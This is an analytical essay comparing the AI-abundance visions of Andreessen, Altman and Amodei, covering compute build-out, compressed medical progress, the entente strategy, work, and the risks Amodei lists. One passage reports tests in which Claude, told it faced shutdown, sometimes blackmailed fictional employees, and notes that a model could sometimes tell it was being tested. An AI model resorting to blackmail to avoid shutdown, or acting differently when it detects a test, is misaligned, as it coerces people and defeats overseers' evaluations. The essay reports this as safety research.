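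He often sums up this goal as intelligence "too cheap to meter". In a March 2026 talk, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he acknowledged that the phrase comes from the energy industry and "didn't quite work" there. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, made it famous in 1954. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but the plants were expensive to build, and customers had to pay for them. Similarly, AI chips and buildings cost much more than the power they consume, so Altman's robots would have to make the data centers cheap too.

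In *Abundant Intelligence*, published in September 2025, Altman proposed "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week", a pace he expected would take years to reach. The factory would then add 52 gigawatts a year, about a ninth of average US electricity demand. Industry estimates at the time put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centers at around $50 billion, so each year's construction would cost $2.6 trillion, or nearly a tenth of the US economy.

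Altman defends the expense by arguing that a shortage of computing power would force the world to choose between benefits such as curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth. He writes that "maybe" AI could work out how to do either with 10 gigawatts, but he gives no reason to think that computing power is the main obstacle to a cure. In the same post he calls more computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue", so he is at least open about OpenAI's commercial interest.

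*The Gentle Singularity* also sets out Altman's two-step plan for safety. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people "really want over the long-term". He gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because they exploit short-term impulses to keep people scrolling. The second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

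The order is sensible, but Altman does not say how anyone would know that the first step was complete, and OpenAI has not waited for it. In *Reflections*, from January 2025, he argued that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from what happens. This works for mistakes people can notice and correct, but it gives less protection against a system capable of doing lasting damage the first time something goes wrong.

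### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the idea of a fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which borrows its title from Altman's essay and offers what the company calls "people-first policy ideas". These include taxes on robots, automatic safety nets and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). AI companies would help start the proposed public wealth fund, which would pay its investment returns to citizens, according to Fortune (2026). The 2021 plan was more demanding because it would have taxed every large company and all private land at a stated rate.

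Altman's tone changed that month as well. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) described a world of widespread flourishing but added that "this outcome is not guaranteed". Altman wrote that a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence, that governments might need new economic models, and that AI developers might have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. He still defended buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue was relatively small, because he believed in universal prosperity.

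OpenAI named a blog Intelligence Age that August. In its opening post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) raised a problem that cheap AI would not solve. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and this has given ordinary people some bargaining power. A state with autonomous weapons, automated offices and tax revenue from data centers could do without their cooperation. Ball, who was writing for himself and not the company, concluded that no amount of economic growth would be worth the loss of that bargaining power.

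Altman remains confident about what AI will be able to do. In July he said "we are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that superintelligence would be "hugely positive" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By December he had moved back slightly, to "the eve of the singularity", in an interview with Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg on the podcast of Andreessen's firm. According to the transcript in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), he expected the next generation of models to invent things that had been impossible to invent before, from better video games to space elevators.

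In the same interview he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" who had reluctantly concluded that AI needs limits. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that his confidence that fully self-improving AI will go well for people is "not super-high". In 2021 he had called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and expected machines that build smarter machines to accelerate it. He now wanted to limit how fast and how far that process could go, and he considered these limits more important than giving everyone access to new models before OpenAI uses them for automated research.

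## Amodei's case for a century of progress in a decade

Amodei builds *Machines of Loving Grace* around the question of what would still slow progress down if AI became as capable as its makers hope, a question Altman mostly passes over. He assumes, rather than argues, that such AI will arrive reasonably soon, and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after that. His best-known answer is that biology and medicine could advance as far in that time as they otherwise would in 50 to 100 years.

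### Powerful AI

Amodei gives powerful AI six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
2. It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
3. It works alone on jobs that last hours, days or weeks, and asks questions when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
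5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on separate tasks or join forces on one.

He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". At those speeds, even one million copies would do as much mental work as 10 million to 100 million people.

In 2024, Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving at the same rate for another year or two. His original forecasts cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so it is too early to judge them.

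### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what powerful AI would do. One is that it would improve itself and then solve every scientific and engineering problem within days. He objects that even geniuses have to build hardware and wait for experiments, and that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks extra intelligence would achieve less and less as other factors limited progress.

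Amodei also disagrees with people who expect very little from powerful AI because they think a lack of real-world data or the slowness of society already limits progress. He takes this view seriously and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising it. But he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could run experiments as well as analyze data.

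To find out where the truth lies between these views, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, the marginal returns to pilots are low because hiring another one achieves little. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when more intelligence goes into it and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can keep the marginal returns to intelligence low.

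| Limit | Example | How AI might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so there may be a minimum time for developing a cancer cure. | Tests on cells in a dish could replace some animal experiments. |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. | AI could speed up the building of a larger accelerator. |
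| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict very far ahead how three bodies will move under each other's gravity. | In biology, better measuring tools can cut through some of the complexity. |
| Constraints from humans | Laws require clinical trials, and regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power. | AI could help improve the trial system or make human trials less necessary. |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light. | It can't. |

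More computing power helps very little with some kinds of complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days to the forecast.

The other limits cap how much extra intelligence alone can speed up progress. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinking would finish it in one year, a tenfold gain. If five of the ten years were spent waiting, the gain would be only twofold. Amodei's forecasts therefore depend on AI shortening the waiting as well as the thinking. He believes it will do so gradually, and says the key question is how fast and in what order.

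### The compressed 21st century

Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field. They accept that AI can analyze data but point out that it cannot make bad data good, and biological measurements are often noisy and hard to interpret. Amodei, a former biologist, replies that he has a different kind of AI in mind, a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new ways of measuring things.

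Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. CRISPR lets scientists edit genes, optogenetics lets them make a brain cell fire by shining a light on it, and CAR-T therapy reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of discoveries would take five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

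The argument depends on the tenfold figure, which Amodei supports with the history of past discoveries. A tiny number of researchers made them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than chance or lengthy experiments. Scientists could have made many of them years earlier. He writes that people had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Some successful projects had little money or little support from other scientists, so ingenuity seems to matter more than resources. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

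These are good reasons to think that talent matters, but none of them yields the number ten. Researchers who make one great discovery also get more money, better equipment and better students, which may explain some of their later successes.

The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA in 1987 but did not know their purpose. Experiments published in 2007 showed that the sequences belonged to an immune system, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, then, scientists lacked a basic fact as well as a clever idea. They worked out what the sequences were for partly by comparing the genomes of many microbes, which other scientists had to sequence first. Cleverer researchers might still have made these advances sooner, but probably not 20 years sooner.

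Amodei's arithmetic also depends on his assumption that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries drove half of all progress and the other half continued at its usual speed, ten times as many of them would make biology as a whole only 5.5 times as fast. Five to ten years would then produce roughly 28 to 55 years of progress.

Amodei does not expect AI to fit 100 years of progress into a single year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal tests, each lasting four months and building on the last. The series takes 20 months however many geniuses work on it, so one series would not fit in a year, but six in a row would fit in a decade. But because many series can run in parallel, Amodei is open to the idea, which he admits may sound absurd, that AI could fit 1,000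 years of progress into five to ten years.

New treatments also have to pass clinical trials, and Amodei attributes much of the delay to the drugs' modest benefits. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would arguably have been enough. He assumes that a highly effective drug could complete the process in about a year.

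By June 2026 Amodei was more worried about this step. He wrote that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that AI would "jam or overload" the system unless governments reformed it. He wanted regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer simulations in place of some slower tests. Without reform, a drug that AI discovered in the third year of powerful AI would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh year, at or just after the end of the period his forecasts cover.

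### Disease, mental illness and poverty

Amodei says he used no rigorous method to draw up his list of medical advances. He expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and to prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease. He thinks cancer deaths and new cases could each fall by 95% or more. He also expects people to gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he calls "biological freedom".

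Amodei's cancer forecast exceeds what a century of progress at the current rate would achieve. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would be 87% lower after 100 years, and a 95% fall would take almost 150. He is roughly right that science is on course to prevent most cancer deaths this century. But better treatment can reduce deaths without reducing the number of people who get cancer, so the trend gives little support to his forecast about new cases.

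Amodei's boldest forecast is that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling "on trend". But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which does not help old people live longer. Amodei concedes that slowing aging is a different task and that he is relying on the trend here. He has some biological evidence, since certain drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and some turtles live for 200 years. Even if a treatment worked, doctors might not know within the decade, because they would have to wait for people to grow old.

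Amodei applies the same reasoning to the brain, though he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease. He guesses that AI will lead to cures or very effective treatments for depression, schizophrenia, addiction and post-traumatic stress disorder. These treatments could come from new drugs, finer tools for recording and controlling neurons, better theories of how the brain computes, or behavioral help such as an AI coach. He also thinks neuroscientists can learn directly from AI research, because artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and he mentions a mechanism that researchers found first in AI systems and later in mice.

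Amodei is less sure about conditions such as psychopathy, in which parts of the brain may have been smaller from the start. For people without any illness, he hopes for better focus, less anxiety, and more frequent moments of love, beauty and inspiration. He leaves out mind uploading (copying a brain into software) because he doubts it could happen within ten years.

Amodei says he is less confident about progress against poverty. Inventing a cure mostly takes intelligence, but delivering it also means dealing with corruption, weak institutions and people who distrust medicine. He is most hopeful about health, because organized campaigns have already eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He suggests aiming for developing countries to be healthier by then than rich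 countries are today.

Amodei offers only what he calls a "dream scenario" for economic growth, in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. Half of that would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technology. He cites as precedent several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year for long periods in the late 20th century. He also warns that automation could make growth harder for countries that have not yet industrialized, a problem he leaves to economists and policymakers.

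Amodei says the dream scenario of 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP per person is about $2,000, up to China's current level in five to ten years. It would take more than ten, because at that rate $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, slightly less than China's $13,000 or so. If the 20% is growth in the whole economy, the region's population growth of about 2.5% a year would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700 per person.

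He also worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines. The people who most need help with decisions might be the ones who turn it down, and they could fall further behind. He does not think anyone should force them, and he takes comfort in the fact that most people who complained about new technologies in the past ended up using them.

### Democracy and the entente strategy

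When Amodei turns to politics, he no longer expects AI to help by default. Both sides in a conflict can use it, and it will probably make propaganda and surveillance much more effective, which would help autocrats. He considers the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and thinks people will have to fight for it.

His plan for doing so is the "entente strategy", a name he takes from a paper that the think tank RAND was about to publish. A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use AI to become militarily superior, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grew,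 its remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better by taking the same deal than by competing.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

For this to work, the coalition has to turn its lead in AI into military strength before its rivals catch up. Amodei's own list of limits suggests this would take time, because factories still have to produce the drones and other weapons that AI designs. In 2026 he argued that the advantage would be enormous anyway, and that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

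Amodei wrote that members of the coalition would share chips freely, defend one another against attacks that use AI, coordinate their safety rules, and give up AI-powered repression. He would like the whole world to join eventually.

Amodei hopes democracies with superior AI could get uncensored information to people living under autocrats. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. In democracies, AI could make courts more impartial, help citizens find compromises, and make sure people get the public services they have a right to. He is much less confident about these ideas than about his medical ones, and says they may be "unrealistically utopian".

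### Work and meaning

Amodei finds work and meaning the hardest of his five subjects to predict, though he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it. He worries less about meaning than about money. He observes that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains even though other people are far better at both. He thinks people find meaning mostly in their relationships, and that they could still spend years on a difficult project that an AI could do better.

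The economic problem is what people will live on. Amodei expects AI to make workers more valuable at first. If AI does 90% of a job, a worker can concentrate on the other 10% and produce up to ten times as much. Even when AI does everything better, people could keep working because of comparative advantage, the principle that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything. But in the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage will no longer protect workers, and the economy will need a different design. He thinks a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of that design, and he does not claim to know the rest.

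### *The Adolescence of Technology*

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an even longer essay on the dangers of AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* called a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei (2026) asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then considers what a national security adviser should worry about.

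| Danger | What could happen | His main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own | Something goes wrong in training, and a model pursues destructive aims that its makers cannot stop. | Train models to have good character, look inside them for warning signs, monitor them in use, and make companies disclose problems. |
| People use AI to destroy | AI guides someone without a biology degree through making a biological weapon. | Filter out such answers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and develop faster vaccines and better protective equipment. |
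| People use AI to seize power | A government or company controls a population with autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda. | Keep chips from China, give democracies AI for defense, outlaw mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and watch AI companies closely. |
| AI disrupts the economy | AI displaces half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and wealth collects in a few hands. | Measure job losses, encourage companies to expand instead of cutting staff, tax the gains, and give more to charity. |
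| Rapid change has side effects | People become addicted to AI, or AI founds a religion and converts millions. | Use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent such problems. |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. Anthropic already uses filters against biological weapons, which Amodei says account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. Because a rival could save that money by leaving the filters out, he thinks companies cannot solve the problem voluntarily and governments may have to act. He would start with transparency laws and add stricter ones as evidence of danger grows.

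Amodei's remedy for side effects is much less substantial. It depends on AI that people can trust, so it works only if they have already dealt with the danger of AI acting on its own.

Amodei does not think that danger is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable, and he relies more on experiments. When Anthropic told Claude in a test that it was about to be shut down, the model sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible, and other companies' models often did the same. Some critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei answers that real training may contain similar traps that developers recognize only afterward. Testing before release may also miss such behavior, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was in a test.

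Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, mostly completes *Machines of Loving Grace*. The earlier essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", and the sequel describes what people would have to get right first. Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word and still expects a century of progress in a decade. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz found the sequel "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements.

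But Amodei has changed his mind on some points. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed even for a short time after powerful AI arrived. He now writes that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, "this logic starts to break down". Even a small cost of dealing with people could make trading with them not worthwhile, and their wages could be very low.

Amodei has also become warier of the governments in his proposed coalition. He still wants democracies to have powerful AI, but he now ranks them second, after China's Communist Party, among those who might abuse it. He compares democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body it protects. AI companies, including his own, are also on his list.

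At one point in the sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei makes his earlier forecast sound bolder than it was. He writes that the first essay suggested sustained economic growth of 10% to 20% a year might be possible, applies that range to the economy in general, and calls much faster growth "almost guaranteed". The first essay gave 20% only as the dream scenario for developing countries and said it would not happen by default.

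Amodei's view of the pace of AI changed more sharply later that year. In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling for slower progress.

Amodei remained optimistic about medicine. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August he conceded that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not delivered. Yet in a clip transcribed in November in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Doctors called his timeline for cancer impossible, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). The new forecast was also less cautious than his original from 2024, when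 he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and started his timeline only at the arrival of powerful AI.

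## The argument the three essays share

Andreessen, Altman and Amodei write at very different lengths and in very different moods, but they rely on much the same argument. None of them sets it out in steps. It goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is one of the main limits on human progress.
2. AI will make intelligence cheap and plentiful.
3. Plentiful intelligence, together with plentiful energy, will produce cures and cheap goods.
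4. These gains can reach everyone.
5. Failing to build AI therefore has a moral cost.

The conclusion also needs the premise that building AI will do more good than harm. People die if a cure comes ten years late, but they could also die in a disaster that slower development would have prevented. Andreessen takes this premise for granted, and Altman expects people to manage the risks as they go. Amodei thinks the premise could be false, which is why he usually writes about risk.

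### The steps, author by author

Andreessen is the bluntest about the value of intelligence, calling it "the ultimate engine of progress" in the manifesto and saying it "makes everything better". Altman only implies this in *The Intelligence Age*, but in *The Gentle Singularity* he describes intelligence and energy as "the fundamental limiters on human progress". Amodei agrees only with conditions, because the marginal returns to intelligence, or "how much does being smarter help with this task", vary by problem.

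The three essays use "intelligence" in slightly different senses. In a footnote, Amodei defines it as a general ability to solve problems, and mentions that researchers dispute whether it is a single ability. Andreessen also calls the market economy "a form of intelligence", and Altman thinks of society as more intelligent than any of its members. In this broader sense, intelligence covers nearly everything people and institutions know how to do, so it is almost trivially true that progress depends on it. But a data center supplies only problem-solving ability. It does not supply courts, trust between strangers, or the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could collect.

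Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could plan an economy, because he suspects that economies are chaotic and that people have to manage them in a mostly decentralized way. But he also reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, better AI would weaken the case against central planning that Andreessen's manifesto partly relies on.

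Altman says the most about why intelligence will become cheap and plentiful. He wrote, "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems". Axios contrasted this with AI in 2024, which still made things up and cost a great deal to run. Altman thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" or take longer. Siegler pointed out that the phrase could mean 3,000 days from the essay's publication, which would end in December 2032, or anything up to about 10,000 days, which would end in early 2052.

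Andreessen is just as confident, writing that people are "poised for an intelligence takeoff", but he gives no date and doesn't explain how AI improves. Amodei assumes this step, saying he would "like to put these issues aside", and mentions AI's low cost mainly as a threat to people's jobs.

Andreessen and Altman pair intelligence with energy in almost the same words. Andreessen called them "ideas, and the power to make them real". A year later, Altman called them "the ability to generate great ideas, and the ability to make them happen". He may have been echoing the manifesto, although he had already backed fusion for years.

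Amodei barely mentions energy, listing it among the uses of AI he will not cover and returning to it briefly when he discusses climate change. In his view, intelligence mostly needs experiments, good data and people's cooperation. These conditions are harder to meet, because a company can buy more electricity but cannot make laboratory mice age faster. In 2025 Altman added another condition, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance), we can theoretically have anything else". He mentions governance only in parentheses, although good governance is scarce and neither chips nor power plants produce it.

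Andreessen has the fewest doubts that everyone will benefit. He says that technological progress "leads to material abundance for everyone", and cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The other 98%, the social surplus, goes to everyone else. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But Nordhaus's estimate covers only the split between innovators and the rest of society, not how that 98% is divided.

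Altman says wide access depends on building enough infrastructure. In *Three Observations* he also admits that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined". Amodei attaches the most conditions, and says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if rich countries gained a lot and poor ones very little. He is more hopeful about access within rich countries, where markets work better and governments are more able to run universal programs. He treats differences in wealth as a separate, harder problem.

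Andreessen states the moral conclusion in its most extreme form. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". By that reasoning, a regulator who delays a vaccine for a month to test it is also a murderer if the vaccine turns out to work. People usually judge such a delay by what the regulator knew at the time and what the test might have found, but Andreessen doesn't consider either.

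Altman makes the argument more gently. Near the end of *The Intelligence Age*, he writes that the benefits are so large that people owe it to themselves and the future to work out how to handle the risks. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he writes that "no one wants to make that choice" between a cancer cure and tutoring, "so let's go build".

Amodei thinks AI's basic development "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail it, so he never concludes that people have a duty to build it. He applies his moral language to what people can still change, which is how dangerous AI will be and who will benefit from it. Although he and Andreessen share most of the argument, they give nearly opposite advice. Andreessen wants people to push AI forward, whereas Amodei expects the market to do that and wants people to guide its development.

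### Shared examples

Andreessen and Altman, but not Amodei, marvel that computers are made of sand. Andreessen writes that "we are literally making sand think", and Altman that people have learned to "melt sand, add some impurities" and turn it into chips that run AI. Chips are made mostly of silicon, which manufacturers do extract from quartz. The image suits an argument about abundance because it suggests that knowledge can turn a nearly worthless material into one of the most valuable products in the world. It leaves out the expense in between, including chip factories that cost around $20 billion each.

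Medicine is the leading example for Andreessen and Amodei. Andreessen says medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Amodei gives biology and health more space than any other subject. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman mentions health care only in passing and singles out other triumphs: fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. Medicine is more prominent in his 2025 posts. It makes the moral conclusion much more persuasive than an example like cheaper entertainment would, because almost everyone wants cures and people can count the lives lost to delay.

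All three present growth as a way out of zero-sum conflict, where one side gains only what another loses. Andreessen says that stagnation leads to "zero-sum thinking" and "internal fighting". Altman hopes that in "an expanding world" people can return to positive-sum games, from which everyone can gain. Amodei wants a "positive-sum outcome" that would help people rise above their squabbles. But growth does not end competition for things that are scarce by nature, such as power and status. Andreessen says that democracies with weak technology "lose to their autocratic rivals", and Amodei's entente strategy is a plan for winning such a competition.

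The three essays also treat the history of technology as evidence. Andreessen lists problems and the inventions that solved them: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, vaccines for pandemics. Altman imagines how prosperous today's world would look to a lamplighter, and Amodei extends the medical progress of the 20th century into the 21st. The record is impressive, but some of the best cases do not support Andreessen's preference for markets. Foundations and governments paid for much of the Green Revolution, and public campaigns eradicated smallpox, as Amodei acknowledges. Amodei also uses history as a warning, recalling that American policymakers wrongly expected trade to make China more liberal.

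### Where the authors part

The table compares the three essays as the authors first published them, with one exception for Altman's earlier proposal on income.

| | Andreessen | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and government | Markets create wealth, and governments should not plan or obstruct. | Says little about either, but wants far more chips and energy. | Markets drive AI forward. Governments help spread the benefits and protect democracy. |
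| Place of risk | Talk of existential risk is part of a campaign against technology. | There will be downsides, and people should start reducing them now. | Risks are the main obstacle to a very good future. |
| Distribution | Falling prices help everyone who buys anything. | Cheap computing power gives everyone access. | Wide access will take deliberate effort, above all in poor countries. |
| Basic income | Rejects it because it would turn people into "zoo animals". | Does not mention it, but proposed yearly payments to citizens in 2021. | Probably a small part of the solution. |
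| Democracy and geopolitics | America and its allies need the strongest technology. | Warns of wars over scarce AI. | Democracies should form a coalition and take the lead. |
| Timing | No dates. | Superintelligence possibly within "a few thousand days". | Powerful AI possibly by 2026, with radical change five to ten years after it arrives. |

Altman's silence about government may be misleading. Siegler thought Altman had most likely timed the essay for the upcoming annual debate of the United Nations General Assembly, and read it as a call for governments to supply resources that money alone can't buy. The passage on infrastructure fits that reading, though Altman does not say whom he is addressing. Two months before the essay, he had also argued in the *Washington Post* for a US-led coalition to keep AI out of authoritarian control, a position close to Amodei's.

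The essays agree least on politics. Andreessen believes technology has a political direction of its own, calling it "liberatory" and "the ultimate open society". Amodei sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". He notes that people once had similar hopes for the internet, which may have helped autocrats more. He thinks AI could come to favor democracy everywhere, but only after democracies control the most powerful systems. The benefit would then come from democracies' lead, and a lead by autocracies could have the opposite effect.

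Amodei also denies that enough intelligence can solve every problem, and he lists factors that limit it. This affects the whole argument, because any of those factors could keep cheap intelligence from producing a cure or a cheaper product. Andreessen allows for no such limits when he says that more technology can solve any material problem.

### Utopians, accelerationists and abundance liberals

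Technological utopianism is the belief that science and technology can bring about an ideal society. In 1977 the philosopher Bernard Gendron broke the modern version into four claims: a technological revolution is under way, technological growth will continue, this growth will end scarcity, and the end of scarcity will eliminate every major social evil. Andreessen and Altman come close to accepting all but the last.

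Amodei rejects that claim directly. He asks readers to suppose that disease, poverty and inequality have shrunk, and reminds them that "humans are still a threat to each other". Altman's remark about miserable rich people also counts against the claim. Andreessen's position is less clear. He limits his promise to material problems, but his list of problems that technology has solved includes isolation, for which people "invented the Internet". Unless he means only physical distance, that is a social problem, and the internet has not solved it. Meyer called the manifesto utopian despite Andreessen's denials, and by Gendron's test it is the most utopian of the three.

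Effective accelerationism has a different goal for progress from the one the three essays share. Verdon and his fellow founders wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life and valued the spread of intelligence and consciousness through the universe. Andreessen's opposition to slowing AI would suit them, but his reason is that a slowdown would cause human deaths. He also writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us". His statement that technology's mission is to advance life "both on Earth and in the stars" is more ambiguous, because he does not say what kind of life.

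Altman and Amodei are further from accelerationism. An accelerationist would see little value in Amodei's caveat that AI's benefits will come "unless the risks derail everything", or in Altman's advice to start work on minimizing harms. A techno-optimist can also prefer some technologies to others, as Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his reply to Andreessen.

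"Abundance" is also the name of a political program. In their book *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that many American shortages result from political choices. Zoning rules prevent people from building homes, and long reviews delay railways and clean power. They want a government that is better at building things, and they write mainly for fellow liberals.

Andreessen sounds much like Klein and Thompson when he writes that America could still build Nixon's nuclear plants "anytime we decide we want to". But he blames the delay on bad ideas and lists "statism" among his enemies, whereas Klein and Thompson want the state to do more and do it faster. Amodei is closer to them when he says that greater "state capacity", a government's ability to carry out its policies, strengthens respect for democracy. Altman shares their interest in infrastructure, but the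 shortage he wants to end is of computing power.

*Abundance* also shares an example with *Machines of Loving Grace* that exposes a weakness in Amodei's argument: the difficulties of Katalin Karikó, whose research made mRNA vaccines possible. Amodei cites her case while arguing that more intelligence would speed up discovery, whereas Klein and Thompson use it to argue that science funding needs reform. Their conclusion follows more naturally, because Karikó already had the idea but lacked grants and support. A million brilliant AI researchers could have the same trouble if the people who approve funding and experiments did not listen to them.

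Housing is an even better test of the difference. Klein and Thompson treat it as a central example of scarcity, and none of the three essays has a plan for it. AI could design an apartment building in minutes, but rents would not fall until a city allowed someone to build it.

### What all three barely discuss

Altman writes a good deal about what AI infrastructure will need but says almost nothing about its effects on people who live nearby. Data centers can raise their electricity bills and strain their water supplies, whether or not they use AI. Altman's figures for an average ChatGPT query, a tiny amount of electricity and about one fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, are a poor guide to the total. One gigawatt running all day would power about 70 billion such queries, more than eight for every person alive, and Altman wanted to add a gigawatt every week, so he evidently expects people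 to use AI for much more demanding work than the average query of 2025. Andreessen and Amodei do not discuss the local effects at all.

The essays also say little about ownership. Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses" makes it easy to forget that a company would own the data center and decide what the geniuses worked on. He suggests that AI systems might run a future economy and distribute resources to people according to values derived from human judgment, but he does not say who would own the systems or be able to overrule them. Andreessen trusts competition to deal with the problem. Only Altman had proposed a remedy, the fund he suggested in 2021.

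The shared argument leaves open who should own the economy. A reader could accept every forecast in the three essays and still agree with the British writer Aaron Bastani. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he also predicted that automation, cheap energy and biotechnology would end scarcity, and he concluded that society should own far more of the economy in common.

Andreessen, Altman and Amodei don't ask whether the public should have a say in whether companies build superintelligence. Amodei comes closest when he admits that some people may not find his vision desirable and opposes forcing anyone to accept AI's benefits. But he is thinking of people who turn down a treatment or a tool, and an individual can't opt out of living in a world that AI has transformed. In 2025 Altman wanted society to decide on "broad bounds" for how people use AI, though he was already building it.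 Andreessen assumes his opponents are wrong and promises to explain to them "that their fears are unwarranted".

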